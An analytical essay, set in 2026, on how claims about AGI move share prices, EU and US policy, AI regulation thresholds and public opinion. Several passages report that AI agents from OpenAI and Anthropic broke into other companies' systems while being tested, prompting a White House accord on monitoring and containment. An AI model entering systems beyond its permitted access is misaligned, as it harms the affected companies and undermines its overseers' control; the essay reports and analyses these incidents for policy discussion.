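Nvidia announced on 12 November that Jensen Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, and its finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive. Nvidia's shares fell by more than 10% before the market opened, according to Onmanorama's *Nvidia CEO and co-founder Jensen Huang steps down* (2026). For a company worth about $4 trillion, that is roughly $400 billion. Huang left after press reports about his private life, including a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. The fall was unrelated to whether AGI had arrived, but it shows how much investors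 valued Huang himself.

Anthropic's listing provides a better record of what changed investors' minds, because The Paypers followed their estimates of its value over several weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What had happened | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Early October | Investors were considering the listing | Up to $2 trillion |
| Late October | Anthropic briefed them on its finances | $1.4–1.5 trillion |
| After 5 November | The Nasdaq 100 share index fell 6.4% in a day | $1.2–1.3 trillion |
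| 18 November | Anthropic set the price at $83 a share | About $1.5 trillion |

The estimates fell after investors saw the accounts and again after a general fall in share prices. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), a copy of a CBS News report, attributes the instability of AI shares that month to the debt used to fund new data centres and the prospect of tighter regulation after the US midterm elections. Strong demand then let Anthropic set its offer price above the planned range of $70 to $78. On the first day, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price.

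None of these changes followed a claim about AGI. The announcement that Claude had helped to prove the Riemann Hypothesis came a day after trading began, so it can't have affected the offer price or the first day's gains. Expectations of much more capable AI may still account for a large part of the $1.5 trillion. They would affect the price for months or years, so a list of daily events would not reveal their effect.

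Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than our ability to oversee it. Companies list every serious risk in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers expect.

OpenAI's pitch to investors also seems to have relied on sales. One of Reuters' sources said in October that the company had told investors that growth accelerated after Astra's launch, and that it projected annualised revenue of $70 billion by year-end. It was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in April. Brockman's AGI claim may have helped, but faster growth would have raised the valuation anyway.

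Analysts' warnings of a bubble are mostly about money too. Janice Quek of the research firm CFRA told WGCU that investors were worried about how companies finance AI and whether it will produce a return. The investment firm Truist studied 32 of the largest stock-market listings ever and found that shares in more than half of the companies fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year. Anthropic's shares could fall as sharply without any change in the prospects for AGI.

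## How do AGI claims affect policy and public expectations?

Governments also act on expectations about AGI before anyone can check them, spending public money and passing laws that are slow to change. An official's belief can seldom be traced to its source, but critics got the European Commission to disclose the basis for one prediction.

### A sentence in a budget speech

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said on 20 May 2025 that when the EU negotiated its current budget, officials thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050 (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*). "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said. She was arguing for the next budget to be more flexible, not announcing an AI policy. The EU had fixed 90% of its 1.2 trillion euro budget in advance, and she cited AI, along with floods and heatwaves,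 as an example of how quickly conditions change. Her argument for flexibility holds even if the date is wrong.

In November, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published an open letter in which 73 scientists asked her to withdraw the statement, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). The Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces the letter. The Commission had disclosed, after what the signatories called a lengthy process, that it relied on statements by Dario Amodei, Jensen Huang and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI. The signatories dismissed these statements as marketing and asked her to seek impartial scientific evidence in future. They also warned that such hype was feeding a speculative bubble, The National (2025) reported.

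The Commission's response is poorly documented. An unsigned web summary, *Ursula von der Leyen on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that a spokesperson defended the remark as responsible planning for rapid development, not a firm prediction. Planning for an early date is sensible even if that date is unlikely, but von der Leyen had made a prediction by telling her audience what the Commission expected.

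Nobody can grade von der Leyen's forecast that AI would "approach human reasoning" in 2026, because the phrase has no defined test. In mathematics, she was closer than most forecasters, who expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to take about nine more years just before one appeared. In work that needs judgement, such as designing useful tests of AI, the models of late 2026 still do badly. The complaint about her evidence is valid whether or not she was right, since all three executives had a commercial interest in the claim and the Commission could have asked people who did not. However, the signatories went too far in calling the statement inaccurate, because in November 2025 they could not know what would happen in 2026 either.

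It is harder to show that beliefs like hers changed EU policy. Shrishak and Birhane (2025) argue in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that speculation about AGI shaped the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission justifies new investment partly by a leap in ability it expects from the next generation of models. The speech cannot have caused the plan, which came out a month earlier, in April 2025. The Commission also wanted computing centres in Europe so that it would depend less on American companies, and might have proposed them without any mention of AGI.

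### From "proven wrong" to "Super Intelligence"

American officials took nearly the opposite view that summer. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, to widespread disappointment, the White House's AI adviser David Sacks wrote that the "doomer" story had been wrong. He said it had predicted that one model would improve itself and leave the others behind, whereas the leading models were close in capability. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the notion of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that had been "effectively proven wrong". One disappointing release could not prove that, because it was evidence against one company gaining a runaway lead but little guide to how good the leading models would be a year later.

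By June 2026, the administration was paying more attention to what frontier models could do. President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine them before release, apparently because of their ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* notes that the order also provides for classified benchmarks. The order opens by saying that the administration will not stifle innovation through burdensome regulation.

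Trump's executive order of 29 September, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a machine that surpasses people in every domain, a stage beyond AGI. The order instead gives the term the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, including spam filters. The order proclaims a new era but contains no finding that AI has passed any particular level. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition that reflects greater abilities.

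The same month's agreement with China shows that the new word adds little, since the two governments used different terms for the same commitments. According to the White House's text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting SI incidents to each other. The Chinese State Council's announcement was almost identical but referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents. It did so even though the White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports.

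Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account is more general, reporting that Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The military principle does not depend on such a definition, because it also applies to simple automated weapons.

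In the United States, the name itself has become disputed. On 28 November, Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would make the name "Super Intelligence" compulsory, but he did not say for whom. The commission had announced no such rule by the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'*.

### The White House accord

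On the day of the renaming order, Trump and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and to keep the models out of computer systems they should not enter. An internal team, an external auditor and a board committee are to check that they do. Jensen Huang, who signed for Nvidia, resigned on 12 November, but the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied it (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

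The accord is voluntary. Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, but nothing published by early October gave it a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. The force's report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due in 120 days, around 1 February 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists dates the White House announced after officials met the companies on 3 December. The companies are to have their internal teams and auditors in place by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. Their board committees aim to meet by the end of January. Outsiders will then be able to see which companies met these dates, but not necessarily what the auditors found.

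A claim about AGI does not seem to have prompted the accord. Concern had grown after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems, and the accord's promise about computer systems addresses such break-ins. Trump repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. A government can evidently reject the larger warnings about AI and still respond to a hazard that has already caused trouble.

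### What the law measures instead

Existing laws rarely mention AGI. The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, a term that sounds similar but has a much lower threshold. A model qualifies if it shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, as ordinary chatbots have done for years. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also uses breadth as a criterion, then narrows its scope by computing power and revenue.

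| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Competent at a wide range of distinct tasks | Trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks |
| Computing threshold | Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes "systemic risk" and adds duties | Above 10^26 operations, the model counts as a frontier model |
| Size of company | No revenue threshold | Heaviest duties only above $500 million a year |
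| Other triggers | The Commission can designate a model for its abilities or its number of users | Companies must assess risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |

A developer can estimate the computing needed to train a model on text with a common approximation,

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens needs about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. It would face the EU's extra duties but fall well short of California's threshold, even though the two laws are concerned with similar dangers.

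Computing power is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Better training methods get more ability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold will gradually miss models it was meant to cover. But a company can calculate how much computing it will use before training begins, and a court can check the figure. Neither is possible for a threshold based on AGI, and even Microsoft and OpenAI eventually removed AGI from the payment terms of their contract.

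Among current American bills, a new draft of the FRONTIER Act comes closest to addressing concerns about AGI. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Representative Lori Trahan wants to add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. An auditor can check how much of that work people still do if the law defines "little". Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but their 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate on a bill, and Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI.

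### Should governments slow the frontier?

In September, Dario Amodei called for companies to pace the development of new models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the call. The general case for acting early can be put in four steps:

1. AI can gain a dangerous ability within months. The best scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% in May to over 60% in September.
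2. Experts may not see it coming, as the forecasts for the Riemann Hypothesis showed.
3. Laws and institutions take years to build. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it entered into force in 2024.
4. Governments therefore have to prepare before there is clear evidence of danger, and slower development would give them time to do so.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the main alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products people build with those methods, and the adoption of those products, which is the slowest of the three. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned buildings and working practices around them. Safety rules slow adoption further in medicine and other risky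 fields. They also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it, and argue that ordinary methods such as limited access, monitoring and human oversight can keep it under control. They want governments to make society more resilient, and warn that trying to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted companies would concentrate power and leave everyone else less able to defend themselves.

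Recent evidence supports part of each case. Experienced programmers gained little measurable speed from AI, and the agents tested in the Remote Labor Index failed at almost all freelance projects in late 2025, so high benchmark scores do not immediately transform the economy. But AI's harms may not require wide adoption, even if its benefits do. Developers were still testing the agents that broke into other companies' systems. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the break-ins were containment failures, which better security can fix. That is plausible for the known incidents, but it depends on security improving at least as fast as the agents do.

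The third step in the case for pacing is also weaker than it looks, since governments can move quickly once an incident has alarmed them. The accord took only weeks, but it is one page long and unenforceable, which suggests that governments acting in a hurry can achieve only a limited amount.

### Measures that suit both views

Mandatory incident reporting gives people who fear rapid progress an early warning and people who expect slow adoption a record of the harms that occur, so it is useful whichever view is right. California already requires some incident reporting. Outside audits are also useful to both groups, because an auditor can check for dangerous abilities and exaggerated claims at the same time. Stronger defences against cyberattacks help whether the attacker is a rogue agent or a criminal, with or without a chatbot. The US–China incident channel requires few resources and could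 prevent a misunderstanding at any level of AI capability.

Governments could also decide in advance which results would justify stricter rules. For example, they could use OpenAI's figures on how often its agents complete the company's own research tasks, if an auditor confirmed them. People who disagree about whether the success rate will rise quickly can still agree on what to do if it does.

The power to stop a model's release is more contentious. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt models that pose catastrophic risks. Someone who sees AI as a normal technology could accept this if it required evidence of a specific hazard, much as regulators ground an aircraft after finding a fault. A general slowdown, by contrast, delays useful products along with dangerous ones. Whether that delay is justified depends mainly on the likelihood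 of a sudden and dangerous jump in ability, which no measure of present harms can settle.

### What does the public expect?

Polls measure how people feel about AI far more often than whether they expect AGI. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, 10% were more excited than concerned, and 38% felt both equally. The question covers everything from chatbots to face recognition, so the answers don't show that people fear AGI.

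*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed Americans in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, and the median respondent expected sentient AI within five years. Sentience means having feelings or experiences, which most definitions of AGI do not require. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the public's median date for AI that reliably completes eight-hour software tasks was 2037. Taken literally, the two results imply that people expect sentient AI by 2028 but reliable AI programmers only by 2037. The surveys asked different people at different times, but many respondents probably have no settled timeline and react to the wording.

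Newer polls are better evidence of the public's political views on AI than of its expectations about AI. Hindustan Times cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% preferred stricter guardrails for AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community, but it doesn't give the exact questions or the sample. In an NBC exit poll at the November 2026 midterms, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Because the question combined the two, some of those voters may have been thinking about data centres' effect on their electricity bills rather than about AI itself.

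The government's new vocabulary will make future poll answers harder to compare. Hindustan Times describes the renaming as an attempt to improve the public's view of AI. A pollster could measure the effect by asking half of a sample about "artificial intelligence" and the other half the same question about "super intelligence".

### Do these beliefs change what people do?

Forbes reported in August 2025 on students who had left Harvard and MIT out of fear of superhuman AI, some of them to work on making it safe. Reporters look for unusual cases, so such stories don't show how many people change their plans because they expect AGI. Enrolment figures would not settle this either. If fewer students choose computer science, the reason may be that there are now fewer jobs for new graduates.

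People who expect AGI to make them rich may save less, while those who fear it will take their jobs may save more. A study that asked people only when they expect AGI, and not how they expect it to affect them, could find no average effect on saving even if many of them had changed how much they save. An experiment would give more convincing evidence if it showed expert forecasts to a random half of its participants and then tracked what all of them studied, earned and saved.

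The exit poll is some evidence that views on AI affect voting. But voters may misjudge their own reasons, and the poll does not separate people who expect AGI from those who dislike today's AI.

### Too much trust and too little

Exaggerated claims can lead people to trust AI systems more than the evidence justifies. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed about two thirds of cases when researchers checked it at a hospital. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found. The tool had learned a shortcut, like the pneumonia detector that identified hospitals from a metal token. On 16 November, the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medical devices in the US, began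 to use "Super Intelligence" in its public communications. Many of the devices it reviews are narrow image classifiers, and a patient can't tell from the new name whether one of them would work on scans from their hospital.

Dismissing real advances also does harm, and the public finds confident sceptics as hard to check as confident executives. Anyone who accepted in August 2025 that imminent AGI had been "proven wrong" could easily have concluded that AI agents would not become a serious security problem soon. The break-ins happened the next summer. They did not show that AGI was near, and a company could have prepared for them without taking a view on whether it was.
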